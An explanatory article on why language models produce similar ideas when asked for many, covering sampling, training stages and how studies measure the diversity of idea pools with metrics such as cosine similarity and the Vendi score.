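# Why language models asked for many ideas give similar ones, and how the diversity of their output is measured

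## How a language model produces a set of ideas

A language model is a program that continues text, and people increasingly use such programs to come up with ideas, such as story plots, research questions and products to sell. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) cites several studies that found these ideas level with human ones on novelty and quality. The ideas also resemble one another, however. In the paper's example, a model asked for ten fitness products gives a list that looks inventive. But when the request is repeated in a hundred fresh sessions (separate conversations with the model), the same needs and kinds of product keep coming back. Computer scientists call this mode collapse, meaning that the model concentrates its probability on a few answers when many others would be acceptable.

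### Text as a series of draws

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the calculation runs again on the slightly longer text. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write the probability of a whole text as a product of these steps:

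P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The probability of each token depends on all the text before it, including the user's request and any ideas already listed. A product idea is therefore the result of dozens of draws, and the early ones determine most of it. After "a collapsible laundry", the word "hamper" is close to certain. Models that reason before they answer also generate their reasoning token by token, and the answer then depends on that reasoning.

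Drawing tokens at random helps avoid the repetition that can come from searching for the most probable text. When Holtzman and colleagues ran such a search with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, the output got stuck in loops, in one case repeating the name of a Mexican university over and over. But drawing from the full distribution gave gibberish, because tens of thousands of unlikely tokens together have a real chance of being picked. Two settings help avoid both problems. Temperature is a number that divides the model's raw score for each token before the scores become probabilities. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the likeliest tokens, and one above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Top-p limits the draw to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales those probabilities to add up to 1. If three tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and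 10 per cent, a temperature of 0.7 changes them to about 69, 26 and 5 per cent, while a top-p of 0.9 removes the third token.

Experiments on idea generation usually report the temperature and top-p they used. Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024), in *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, ran GPT-4 at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 1.0, which excludes no tokens. Users of the newest models mostly cannot choose these settings. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave temperature and top-p out of their requests. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells them to remove both unless they have set the model's reasoning effort to "none", an option that GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model the guide covers, does not offer.

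### Where the probabilities come from

Training sets the probabilities in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training stages are easy to see because their data and intermediate versions are all public.

The first and by far the longest stage is text prediction. The developers ran the model over as many as 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and other writing, adjusting it at each step to give the actual next token a higher probability. This training rewards the model for matching how often people write different things. Deng and colleagues point out that the model ends up with the distribution of the whole body of text, whereas each person has only a small and peculiar sample of it. This stage produces a base model, but even a base model is no longer purely a record of human writing. Ettinger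 and colleagues followed the main run with 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge, and included instructions and worked reasoning in that mix. A recent base model is therefore an imperfect baseline for judging the effects of later training.

All training after the base model is called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect requests paired with good answers and train the model to predict the answers, with the same next-token objective as before.

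Preference training comes next. It uses pairs of answers to the same request, in which a judge preferred one answer to the other. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a second model, the reward model, to people's choices, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on the chosen and rejected answers, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains in summarizing one such recipe. The last of the usual stages is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming exercises, where a fixed rule decides whether each attempt earns a reward.

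Prediction and fine-tuning train the model to match a body of text. The later stages, preference training and reinforcement learning, reward it for individual answers that score well, so it gets the same reward for repeating one good answer as for giving fifty different good ones.

Developers do not always follow the usual order. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares models before and after post-training, including a version of the open model Apertus that went through reinforcement learning before DPO, and a line of Olmo 3 models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no fine-tuning on example answers. Post-training is also short compared with training the base model. For the large reasoning model in the Olmo 3 family, Ettinger and colleagues report about 47 days on the base model and about 9 on everything after it.

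### One session, many sessions, many models

Meincke and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a hundred ideas for new products for college students in the United States. Each product had to be a physical good, not a service or software, with a retail price below about 50 dollars. They asked for each idea in a paragraph of 40 to 80 words.

A list prompt is a single request for many ideas. If it asks for a hundred, the model writes them all in one session, so the sixtieth depends on the fifty-nine before it. The model can use the earlier ideas to avoid repetition, but they also make similar ideas more likely. Holtzman and colleagues found that in GPT-2 the probability of a phrase rose each time it was repeated.

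Someone could instead use a repeated prompt, asking for one product in each of a hundred separate sessions. Every answer then comes from the same starting distribution, because no session has access to the others. If the model gives the laundry hamper a probability of one in five, about twenty of the hundred answers will be laundry hampers. The number of requests does not reliably show which arrangement was used. Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o produce ten ideas through ten separate requests, but each request included the earlier answers, so the ten ideas belong to one session.

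A set of ideas can also come from giving the same prompt to models from several companies. How much their answers overlap then depends on how much their training data and post-training have in common.

A model can do badly in one of these settings and well in the others, though researchers and journalists often treat them as the same. For example, a model might settle on a theme early in each session. One session yields a hundred laundry aids, the next a hundred desk lamps, and a third a hundred gadgets for cooking in a dormitory. Each list is poor because within-session diversity is low, but between-session diversity is high, so a company that pools thirty sessions gets a wide range of products.

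Now imagine that every list runs from hampers to bicycle locks to blenders with no two items alike, and that it is nearly the same list each time. A student who asks once will notice nothing wrong. A class of two hundred students who each ask once will hand in the same few dozen products. (The hamper is a real favourite: a collapsible one tied for the most common idea among those Meincke and colleagues checked for repeats.)

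Even if one model's lists are wide-ranging and vary from session to session, a rival company's model might cover the same range of ideas. Paying for the second model would then add hardly any product ideas that the first would not eventually have produced.

To measure how varied a set of ideas is, researchers need a way to decide when two ideas are variants of each other. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs, too many to judge by hand in every experiment, so most studies use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and the model that computes it places texts with similar meanings close together. For example, the embeddings of a travel sewing kit and a clothing repair kit are closer together than those of a heated mug and a study lamp. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings.

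### Why spread matters when only the best idea counts

Most people who gather ideas intend to keep only one or two, so a pool of similar ideas is a greater loss to them than to someone who intends to use them all. *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, 2010) gives the example of a company looking for a new product. The company would rather have 99 bad ideas and one outstanding one than a hundred merely good ones, whereas a factory would prefer all its products to be good.

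Idea generation can be modelled as a series of independent draws from a distribution of quality. If F(z) is the chance that one idea is worth no more than z, then the chance that the best of n ideas is worth no more than z is F(z)ⁿ, which shrinks as n grows. The expected value of the best idea therefore depends on the number of ideas, their average quality and how much their quality varies. An experiment with students shows how much comparing the best ideas can differ from comparing averages. The students worked in groups of four for thirty minutes, either together throughout or alone for the first ten minutes and then together. The groups that began alone produced about 28 ideas, compared with 12 for the others. Their average idea was better by roughly 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, but their five best ideas were better by almost 0.9.

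The cost of near-duplicates follows from the same model. Let the value of each idea be an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, so that the average idea is worth 0 and the unit is one standard deviation. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the integral from which the expected value of the best of n draws follows:

E(best of n) = n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

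Here φ is the normal density and Φ the cumulative probability. By symmetry, the expected gap between the best and worst draws is twice the expected value of the best draw. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) lists that gap as 3.078 for 10 draws and 5.015 for 100, so the best draw is expected to be about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100. If a hundred ideas amount to only ten distinct ones, the expected quality of the best idea therefore falls by almost one standard deviation. An idea at 2.51 beats about 99.4 per cent of all ideas, and one at 1.54 beats about 94 per cent.

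If a hundred ideas amount to only fifty distinct ones, the best idea is on average just a quarter of a standard deviation worse, since the best of 50 still averages 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. The loss becomes large when repetition leaves only a handful of distinct ideas.

All this assumes that near-duplicates have the same value. Girotra and colleagues argue that the quality of a product idea depends on the need it addresses and the solution it proposes, which suggests that two ideas sharing both should be about equally good. Their data only partly support this. Groups whose ideas built on one another showed less variation in quality when it was measured by consumers' intent to buy, but not when it was measured by business value. The calculated loss from clustering depends heavily on this assumption. If half of the variance in value came from an idea's cluster and half from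 the idea itself, the best of a hundred ideas in ten clusters of ten would be about 2.35 standard deviations above the mean, and clustering would lower its value by less than 0.2 standard deviations. The loss reaches one standard deviation only in the worst case, when variants of an idea are interchangeable.

The calculation also holds average quality fixed. Meincke and colleagues note that anyone can increase diversity by adding bad ideas, such as a pill that makes students healthy, good-looking and smart. A method that turned ten distinct ideas into a hundred but made the average idea one standard deviation worse would gain nothing. They measured only diversity and left it to later work to show that the best idea in a more diverse pool is better.

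Somebody then has to recognise the best idea. The groups in the 2010 experiment did this poorly, and their rankings had a correlation below 0.2 with those of independent judges. If an idea's value and the chooser's opinion of it are both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.2, the idea chosen from a hundred distinct ones averages only 0.5 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.3 for one chosen from ten. Such a chooser misses most of the benefit of the larger pool.

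## How the diversity of a set of ideas is measured

A diversity score depends on how researchers judge the similarity of two ideas and how they combine many such judgements into one number for the idea pool (the whole set of ideas under study). They have paired these choices in so many ways that published scores are hard to compare. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) collects 21 ways of scoring a pool from its embeddings alone. One calculation had three names, and the name Remote-Clique referred to two different calculations.

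### Judging how alike two ideas are

The cheapest methods compare wording. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in the pool as a proportion of all its n-grams:

distinct-n = number of different n-grams ÷ total number of n-grams

Self-BLEU adapts a score from machine translation. BLEU measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation, and in Self-BLEU the other texts in the pool serve as the references:

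Self-BLEU = average over all texts of BLEU(text, the other texts)

A high Self-BLEU therefore means low diversity.

Longer texts get lower distinct-n scores, because words such as "the" and "with" keep coming back. Expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD) corrects for this. It divides the number of different n-grams, D, by the number that would turn up on average if someone drew the same total, C, evenly from a vocabulary of V:

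EAD = D ÷ (V × [1 − (1 − 1/V)^C])

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), average it over n-grams of one to five words.

None of these scores accounts for meaning. "A collapsible laundry hamper" and "a folding basket for dirty clothes" describe the same product, but they share only the word "a", so their distinct-1 is 0.9. "A heated travel mug" and "a heated travel blanket" describe different products, but their distinct-1 is only 0.63.

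Embeddings offer a way round this problem. If vᵢ and vⱼ are the embeddings of two ideas, their cosine similarity is

s(i, j) = (vᵢ · vⱼ) ÷ (|vᵢ| |vⱼ|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the lists' size. Meincke and colleagues computed similarities with Google's Universal Sentence Encoder and published some of the pairs of ideas from their experiment on products for students. A heated mug and a study lamp have a similarity of 0.36. The lamp and a set of highlighters with a light in the tip, which serve a similar purpose, score 0.59. Two seat cushions, one of gel and one of memory foam, score 0.74, and two sewing kits score 0.82.

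An entailment classifier is a model that reads two texts and decides whether one follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. A simple score built on it is

entailment score = (contradicting pairs − entailing pairs) ÷ all pairs

Karouzos and colleagues use a version in which a value above 1 means contradictions outweigh entailments. This measure suits opinions and factual claims, although they note that contradictory answers may reflect incoherence rather than a range of views. It is less useful for product ideas, since an idea for a laundry hamper neither implies nor contradicts one for a desk lamp.

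Another approach sorts ideas into classes of equivalent answers instead of measuring how similar they are. Either people or a model can do the sorting. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that the NoveltyBench team trained for this purpose on answers written by people. It scored 0.81, which means that, given one pair of answers that people consider equivalent and one pair that they do not, it would identify the equivalent pair about 81 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5.

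Ideas can also be classed by broader categories. Deng and colleagues label each fitness product idea with one of nine industry contexts, one of nine psychological needs and one of ten product forms. They then report three scores for a pool of ideas: how many of the 28 categories it covers, how many of the 810 possible combinations it covers, and the average number of labels on which two ideas differ. In their example, a coaching subscription for endurance and a piece of smart equipment for strength both serve the need for progress. The pair covers five categories and two combinations, and the two ideas differ on two of their three labels.

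Ideas that differ only within a category get the same labels. Deng and colleagues put a portable dumbbell set for travellers in the categories strength, convenience and traditional equipment. A resistance band that fits in a pocket would presumably get the same three labels, so the two products would count as one combination.

### Turning the comparisons into one number

Most studies simply average the similarities over all pairs of ideas. For a pool of n ideas,

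mean similarity = sum of s(i, j) over all pairs ÷ [n(n − 1)/2]

Some report 1 minus this value and call it mean distance. The choice of pairs determines which kind of narrowness the average describes. Pairs from one session give within-session diversity, and pairs that join ideas from separate sessions give between-session diversity. For two models, Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025), in *Creativity Benchmark*, take N answers from each to the same prompt and average the distance over all N² cross pairs:

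D(a, b) = (1/N²) × sum of [1 − s(i, j)], with i from model a and j from model b

A model's answers vary from one request to the next, so even for two copies of the same model, D(a, b) would be above zero, at about the average distance between that model's own answers. Two models therefore differ in their ideas only to the extent that D(a, b) exceeds the distances between answers from the same model.

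Deng and colleagues measure between-session diversity by scoring only the first idea of each session, which no earlier idea can have influenced. To measure within-session diversity, they count the categories a session has covered after each of its ten ideas and fit a straight line to the counts. The line's slope can be at most 3, because each new idea adds at most one category of each of the three types.

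Rao's quadratic entropy, which ecologists also use, is close to mean distance. It is the expected difference between two ideas picked at random from the pool:

Q = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ d(i, j)

Here pᵢ is the share of the pool that idea i makes up, and d(i, j) is the distance between ideas i and j. If ideas have labels and d is 1 for different labels and 0 for the same one, Q is the chance that two ideas drawn at random have different labels. With cosine distances and n equally weighted ideas, Q is (1 − 1/n) times the mean pairwise distance. The small correction is needed because the same idea can be drawn twice.

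Mean similarity can hide clustering completely. Suppose pool A has two near-duplicate ideas for hampers and two for lamps, with a similarity of 0.9 between the hampers, 0.9 between the lamps, and 0 between any hamper and any lamp. Two of the six pairs score 0.9 and four score 0, so the mean is 0.3. Pool B also has four ideas and a mean of 0.3, but every pair in it scores 0.3. Someone looking for a new product would much prefer pool B.

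Counting unique ideas distinguishes pool A from pool B. Meincke and colleagues treat an idea as a repeat if its similarity to any earlier idea is 0.8 or more, a threshold they chose by trial. By that rule, pool A has two unique ideas and pool B has four. However, the count can depend on the order of the ideas. If idea 2 resembles ideas 1 and 3, but those two do not resemble each other, the order 1, 2, 3 gives one unique idea and the order 1, 3, 2 gives two. Deng and colleagues avoid this by linking all similar pairs and counting each linked group as one concept, but a long chain of similar pairs can then join two quite different ideas.

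The distance from each idea to its nearest neighbour also reveals near-duplicates, without needing a threshold. Su and colleagues call the average of these distances the Chamfer distance. It is 0.1 in pool A and 0.7 in pool B. Meincke and colleagues plot the similarity of each new idea to the closest earlier one to see when a model starts to run out of ideas.

The Vendi score uses all the similarities at once. *The Vendi Score* (2022) takes its starting point from ecology, where a common measure of diversity is the exponential of the entropy of the species' shares:

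effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Ten equally common species give an effective number of 10, and ten species of which one is dominant give a number closer to 1. To use this formula, an ecologist must first sort the animals into species. The Vendi score replaces the shares with numbers computed from the similarities, so nobody has to sort anything. The calculation has three steps:

1. Write the similarities as a square table K with n rows and n columns, with 1s on the diagonal because each idea is identical to itself.
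2. Divide the table by n and compute its eigenvalues λ₁ … λₙ. These are n numbers that describe how the pool spreads over independent directions, and they add up to 1.
3. Treat the eigenvalues as shares: Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

Four unrelated ideas have four eigenvalues of 0.25 and a score of 4, while four identical ideas have one nonzero eigenvalue, equal to 1, and a score of 1. In pool A, each near-duplicate pair produces an eigenvalue of 0.475 for what the two ideas share and one of 0.025 for what distinguishes them, which gives the pool a score of 2.4. Pool B has one eigenvalue of 0.475 and three of 0.175, which gives a score of 3.6.

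| Score | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise similarity | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Rao's quadratic entropy | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| Mean distance to nearest neighbour | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Unique ideas at a 0.8 threshold | 2 | 4 |
| Vendi score | 2.4 | 3.6 |

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family of scores with different orders, matching a family of diversity indices in ecology. Higher orders give more weight to what is common in the pool. At the highest order, the score is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue. That is 2.1 for both pools, so whether a score in this family distinguishes them depends on its order.

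An effective number also doesn't show the shape of the distribution. Two equally common ideas have an effective number of 2. A pool in which one idea makes up 88 per cent of the answers and twelve others make up 1 per cent each has an effective number of 1.9, though someone who asked many times could get all thirteen ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore advise reading the number together with the share of the most common idea. Their figures also depend heavily on a counting rule. They labelled 750 metaphors about time, written by 15 models, according to what each metaphor compared time to. Some answers offered several metaphors. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2 when these answers were counted in full and 1.9 when only answers with a single metaphor were counted.

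Scores from pools of different sizes are rarely comparable. Mean similarity does not systematically change as a pool grows, but the proportion of unique ideas falls, because each new idea has more earlier ones it could match. In Deng and colleagues' data, 86 per cent of GPT-4o's ideas were unique in pools of 100, but only 48 per cent were in the full pool of 990. About 99 per cent of human ideas were unique at both sizes, so the gap between GPT-4o and humans grew from 13 percentage points to 51.

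### Estimating how many ideas a prompt could yield

Meincke and colleagues also estimated how many different ideas a prompt could produce, with a method ecologists use to count fish. An ecologist catches some fish, marks them and throws them back. If many fish in later catches have marks, the population is small. In idea generation, a repeated idea is the equivalent of a marked fish caught again.

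Suppose a prompt can yield T ideas, all equally likely. Once u of them have appeared, the chance that the next one is new is 1 − u/T. Adding up these chances over N ideas gives, to a close approximation,

u = (1/a)(1 − e^(−aN)), where T = 1/a

The researcher knows N and u and solves for a by computer. With about 1,200 ideas of which 11.7 per cent are repeats, u is about 1,060 and T about 4,700. The equation is nearly the same as the denominator of the EAD formula, which predicts how many different words will appear from the size of the vocabulary. Here the calculation runs the other way, estimating the size of the whole pool of ideas from the number of different ones seen.

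The estimate of 4,700 is for a prompt that Deng and colleagues call chain-of-thought and others might call draft-and-revise. GPT-4 first listed short titles, then changed them to be bolder and more different, then wrote the descriptions. For a plain list prompt, Meincke and colleagues report 13.8 per cent repeats and an estimate of about 3,700. A difference of two percentage points in repeats therefore changed the estimate by about a thousand ideas.

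The method assumes that all ideas are equally likely and that each is drawn independently. Neither assumption holds here, and the resulting errors push the estimate in opposite directions. If there were 4,700 equally likely ideas, each would appear about 0.26 times on average in a sample of 1,200, but Meincke and colleagues found the collapsible laundry hamper 30 times in a sample of that size, drawn from several prompts. Such common ideas produce repeats early, which makes the estimate too low. However, each run of 1,200 came from one long session, so GPT-4 could avoid its earlier ideas, which makes the estimate too high.

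The count also depends on the similarity threshold. Meincke and colleagues describe the two seat cushions, with a similarity of 0.74, as almost identical, but the 0.8 threshold counts them as two ideas. They say the method estimates how many ideas one prompting technique can produce, not how many product ideas exist. It is more useful for comparing prompts under the same threshold than for estimating a total.

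### Tests of the scores

To test a diversity score, researchers need sets of texts whose diversity they already know. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, had crowd workers write such sets. Each worker wrote five responses to a prompt, as different as possible in content, then rephrased one of them five times while keeping its meaning. A score that measures diversity of content should be higher for the five different responses than for the five paraphrases.

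Tevet and Berant collected 200 sets for each of three tasks and calculated how well each score's ranking of the sets matched the true division. Other crowd workers rated the diversity of the same sets from 1 to 5.

| Rank correlation with true content diversity | Ending a story | Replying to a comment | Continuing three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Cosine similarity of Sentence-BERT embeddings | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
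| Human ratings | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

True diversity had only two levels, so even a perfect score could reach only about 0.87. Human ratings of the story endings were therefore almost faultless. Embeddings did much better than word counts and somewhat worse than people, but part of their success came from wording. Tevet and Berant also assembled a harder collection in which word counts carried no information about content, and every automatic score based on a language model did worse on it. On replies to comments in that collection, human ratings reached 0.7 and the best embedding score reached 0.6.

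The experiment is now a historical baseline, since it used embedding models from 2019 and sets of five responses, each about a sentence long. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that nobody had repeated it with current embedding models, real users' open-ended requests and many answers per request. They also wrote that no measure of sameness had been validated at the scale on which researchers now use it. In answers from 43 models, shared with them by another research team, cosine similarity only modestly predicted whether two answers expressed the same idea.

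In October 2026, Su and colleagues tested diversity scores without asking people for ratings. They built collections of 10,000 items and changed either variety, balance or disparity at a time. Variety is the number of categories, balance is how evenly the items are spread over them, and disparity is how different the categories are from each other. In a pool of student products, variety would be the number of kinds of product, balance would depend on whether most of the products are hampers, and disparity would depend on whether the kinds are all forms of storage or range from storage to cooking. One version of the test used artificial points in space, and the other used sentences from Wikipedia, with an article's topic as the category. In both, a good score should rank the collections from least to most diverse.

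Mean pairwise distance, the most widely used score, did fairly well on the artificial points, but its correlation with the correct order fell by about half on the sentences. The average correlation on the sentences was 0.88 for graph entropy, which links the embeddings into a network and measures the network's structure, and 0.77 for the Vendi score. Su and colleagues advise against mean pairwise distance and recommend graph entropy, then the Vendi score, for anyone not interested in one particular aspect of diversity. None of the 21 scores responded to only one aspect, so a rise in a score is not enough to tell which aspect changed.

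This result fits the two-pool example, but it may not fully carry over to idea pools, because the test used very large collections of single sentences, whereas most idea pools contain a hundred or a thousand paragraphs. The test also covered only the order in which the score ranked the collections, and a score can rank pools correctly but still misrepresent how much their diversity differs.

In pilot tests, Tevet and Berant found that people rate a varied set as less diverse when its texts are bad, so they had workers rate the quality of one response first and then told them to ignore quality when judging diversity. People also struggled to rate more than ten responses at a time. Tevet and Berant also found that one rating of the whole set was more accurate than an average of ratings for each pair, and cost a third as much.

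Quality also appears to have influenced diversity ratings in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026). Three people rated sets of five stories from three training methods for each of 30 prompts. One method did relatively worse with the raters than on the automatic diversity score, and the paper suggests this was because its stories were poorer. The automatic score, which came from a model trained to reward diversity, matched the human ranking of the methods better than cosine distance did. This is thin evidence for the trained score, because two rankings of three methods agree by chance one time in six.

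Human raters are slow and expensive, so some researchers have a language model rate diversity instead. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) uses such ratings to test other diversity scores. Its instructions call for sentences that offer different perspectives on the same topic, so going off topic does not count as diversity. Schaeffer and colleagues object that using models to judge models is circular. They cite studies in which model judges preferred text resembling their own and gave different ratings when the request was reworded.

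Bhat and colleagues compared three language models as judges with 678 marketing professionals and found weak, inconsistent correlations. But both groups judged creative quality, not diversity. The models they judged were also very close in quality. The professionals preferred the top model to the bottom one only about 61 per cent of the time, so even a reliable judge could have ranked them differently.

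### Wording, length and the choice of embedding model

Word-based and embedding-based scores can move in opposite directions. Karouzos and colleagues had Olmo 3 models write stories at different stages of post-training. In the version trained to reason before answering, the word-based score EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the mean cosine distance between embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Judged by EAD alone, post-training would have appeared to make the stories far more varied.

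Embeddings also reflect wording, and Deng and colleagues argue that this distorts comparisons between people and models. Two people in their experiment suggested eating more fruit, one adding vegetables and the other listing apples, oranges, bananas and cherries. The cosine similarity of these two ideas was only 0.37. A model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71, largely because both descriptions mention sensors, tracking and a companion app. Because people phrase the same thought in many ways while a model describes different products in the same style, cosine similarity would make people's ideas look more diverse than they are and models' ideas look less diverse than they are.

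The fruit example is convincing, but the kettlebell example is less clear because the two products have a lot in common. Under Deng and colleagues' own scheme, they would probably share two of the three labels, product form (smart equipment) and psychological need (progress), and differ only in the type of exercise. That is not far from the similarity measured with embeddings.

Deng and colleagues tested how much the choice of score matters by applying five scores to the same ideas from people and from GPT-4o. They drew many pools of a hundred ideas, ten from each of ten people or ten sessions, and divided the average gap between people and model by the standard deviation across pools. The three category scores gave gaps of 5.0 to 6.8 standard deviations. An embedding score that compares each idea with the average of all the others gave a gap of 16.4, which is 2.4 to 3.3 times as large. The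 finding that embeddings exaggerate the gap two- or threefold comes only from this score. The other embedding score, the percentage of unique ideas at a threshold of 0.8, gave a gap of 4.6, smaller than any of the category scores gave.

Even the gap of 16.4 is partly due to the method of comparison. Dividing by the standard deviation produces a larger gap for scores that vary little from pool to pool, and this one hardly varied among the model's pools. In raw terms, people scored 11.5 and the model 7.0, a ratio of about 1.6. For category combinations, the figures were 59 and 40, a ratio of about 1.5. Deng and colleagues say that the comparison does not reveal a true gap or a factor by which embeddings inflate it. On all five scores, though, people's ideas were more diverse than those the model produced with its default prompt.

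Category scores avoid the problem of wording but depend on whoever defines and assigns the categories. Deng and colleagues had one of Anthropic's Claude models draft a scheme, revised it themselves, and had GPT-4o label every idea. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the same ideas, its labels matched GPT-4o's in 77 per cent of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.70 overall, ranging from 0.64 for psychological need to 0.75 for product form. Switching the labeller raised the number of combinations in the human pool from 208 to 224 but didn't change which conditions were most and least diverse. The labels are therefore fairly consistent between the two models, but this comparison doesn't show whether people would sort the ideas in the same way.

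Length affects diversity measures based on embeddings as well as those based on word counts. Meincke and colleagues point out that two descriptions of the same idea should have a similarity of 1 even if one is padded or in another language, but in practice they do not. One precaution is to limit the length of the ideas requested, as they did by asking for 40 to 80 words. Another is to check afterwards whether length could explain the result. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of a request for metaphors, which changed the median length of the answers to between 0.74 and 3 times the original. The rewording that raised diversity most also produced the shortest answers, so longer answers cannot have caused the increase. Karouzos and colleagues likewise found that length did not explain which of their models gave the most diverse output.

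A similarity value means little unless the embedding model is named. In Meincke and colleagues' study, students' ideas had an average similarity of 0.24 under the Universal Sentence Encoder. Using OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of about 0.7 between answers that gave different ideas for the same prompt, which is why the right baseline for such scores is disputed. The tasks also differed, but a threshold of 0.8 is clearly not equally strict in both settings. The choice of embedding model can also change how well a diversity score works. In Su and colleagues' test, mean pairwise distance measured both variety and balance poorly with one model and reasonably well with another. With a third, it measured balance well but variety poorly.

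More sophisticated formulas still have this dependence. A hundred different products would have a Vendi score of only about 7 if every pair had a similarity of 0.71, as the kettlebell and the jump rope do. The score is an effective number of ideas only if unrelated ideas have a similarity near 0, and unrelated answers to a single prompt often have a higher similarity than that.

### Counting only good answers

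Because bad answers can raise a diversity score, some researchers score only the answers that meet a standard of quality. Karouzos and colleagues do this for tasks with checkable answers. They take 16 answers to each question and compute the mean cosine distance twice, once over all the answers and once over the correct ones. If post-training lowers only the first figure, the model's mistakes have become less varied, but if it lowers both, so have its correct answers.

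Counting only correct answers can change how a fall in diversity is interpreted. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow formatting instructions, 83 per cent of the fall remained under this restriction. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10 per cent remained. Karouzos and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Shypula and colleagues, which applied a similar quality standard and found that preference-tuned models kept more diversity among their high-quality outputs.

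The ranking of models can also depend on whether a measure accounts for how many usable ideas remain after filtering. Suppose one model gives ten ideas, of which only two are usable, and those two are completely unrelated. Another gives ten usable ideas with a similarity of 0.5 between every pair. The average distance between usable ideas is 1.0 for the first model and 0.5 for the second, though a product team would rather have the second model's list. The Vendi score of the usable ideas favors the second model, with 5.3 against 2.0 for the first, because it rises with the number of ideas as well as with the differences between them.

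Product ideas can't be checked against an answer key, so a person or a language model has to judge which ones are usable. Using people is as slow and expensive as having them rate diversity. A language model rates text like its own more highly, so it can filter out the unusual ideas that the diversity score is meant to count.

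## Long lists of ideas compared with ideas from many people

In 2021, before language models were in wide use, 50 MBA students on a product design course competed to think of physical products that college students would buy for 50 dollars or less. Researchers have since compared the students' ideas with those of language models several times, most recently in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026).

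The first comparison, by Girotra, Meincke and colleagues (2023) in *Ideas Are Dimes A Dozen*, was of quality. They gave GPT-4 essentially the same prompt as the students, asking for ten ideas at a time, and in a second run added some highly rated student ideas as examples. They then asked potential customers how likely they were to buy each product. The average likelihood was 40.4 per cent for the students' ideas, 46.8 per cent for GPT-4's, and 49.3 per cent for GPT-4's with examples. The team hoped that one person with a model could now write down nearly every idea that a very large group would reach after days or weeks of work. But *Ideas Are Dimes A Dozen* did not examine how similar the ideas were to each other, and leaves that as an open question.

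Meincke and colleagues took it up half a year later. They tried 35 ways of prompting GPT-4 for student products. For most of these they ran ten sessions of a hundred ideas each, calculated the mean cosine similarity within each session, and averaged the ten results. These are some of their scores:

| Source of the ideas | Mean similarity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.243 |
| Draft-and-revise prompt | 0.255 |
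| "You are an extremely creative entrepreneur" | 0.348 |
| "You are Steve Jobs" | 0.368 |
| Promise of a 200-dollar tip | 0.374 |
| Base prompt | 0.377 |
| "You are the most boring person alive" | 0.383 |
| Advice from a *Harvard Business Review* article | 0.387 |
| Five good ideas as examples | 0.403 |
| "You are an entrepreneur" | 0.406 |
| The same five examples, with their similarity scores | 0.432 |

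Many of the prompts made little difference. Meincke and colleagues found that differences between pools of a thousand ideas became statistically significant at about 0.01. By that standard, offering GPT-4 a tip, threatening to turn it off, saying please or telling it to be boring had no detectable effect.

Asking explicitly for diverse ideas seems to have made them more similar. Three of the prompts told GPT-4 to act as an entrepreneur, an extremely creative entrepreneur or Steve Jobs, and asked for the most novel ideas the world had ever seen, with no two the same. When the researchers added that it was extremely important for the ideas to be "diverse and bold", mean similarity rose for all three prompts, from 0.368 to 0.390, from 0.354 to 0.393, and from 0.371 to 0.387.

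The prompt that contained similarity scores produced the most similar ideas. It listed five good ideas, including a compact printer and noise-cancelling headphones, with a table of how similar they were to each other, and then made the usual request. The examples alone accounted for about half of the increase in similarity over the base prompt. The prompt gave scores only for the examples, not for GPT-4's own ideas, so it is a weak test of whether a model can use feedback about similarity.

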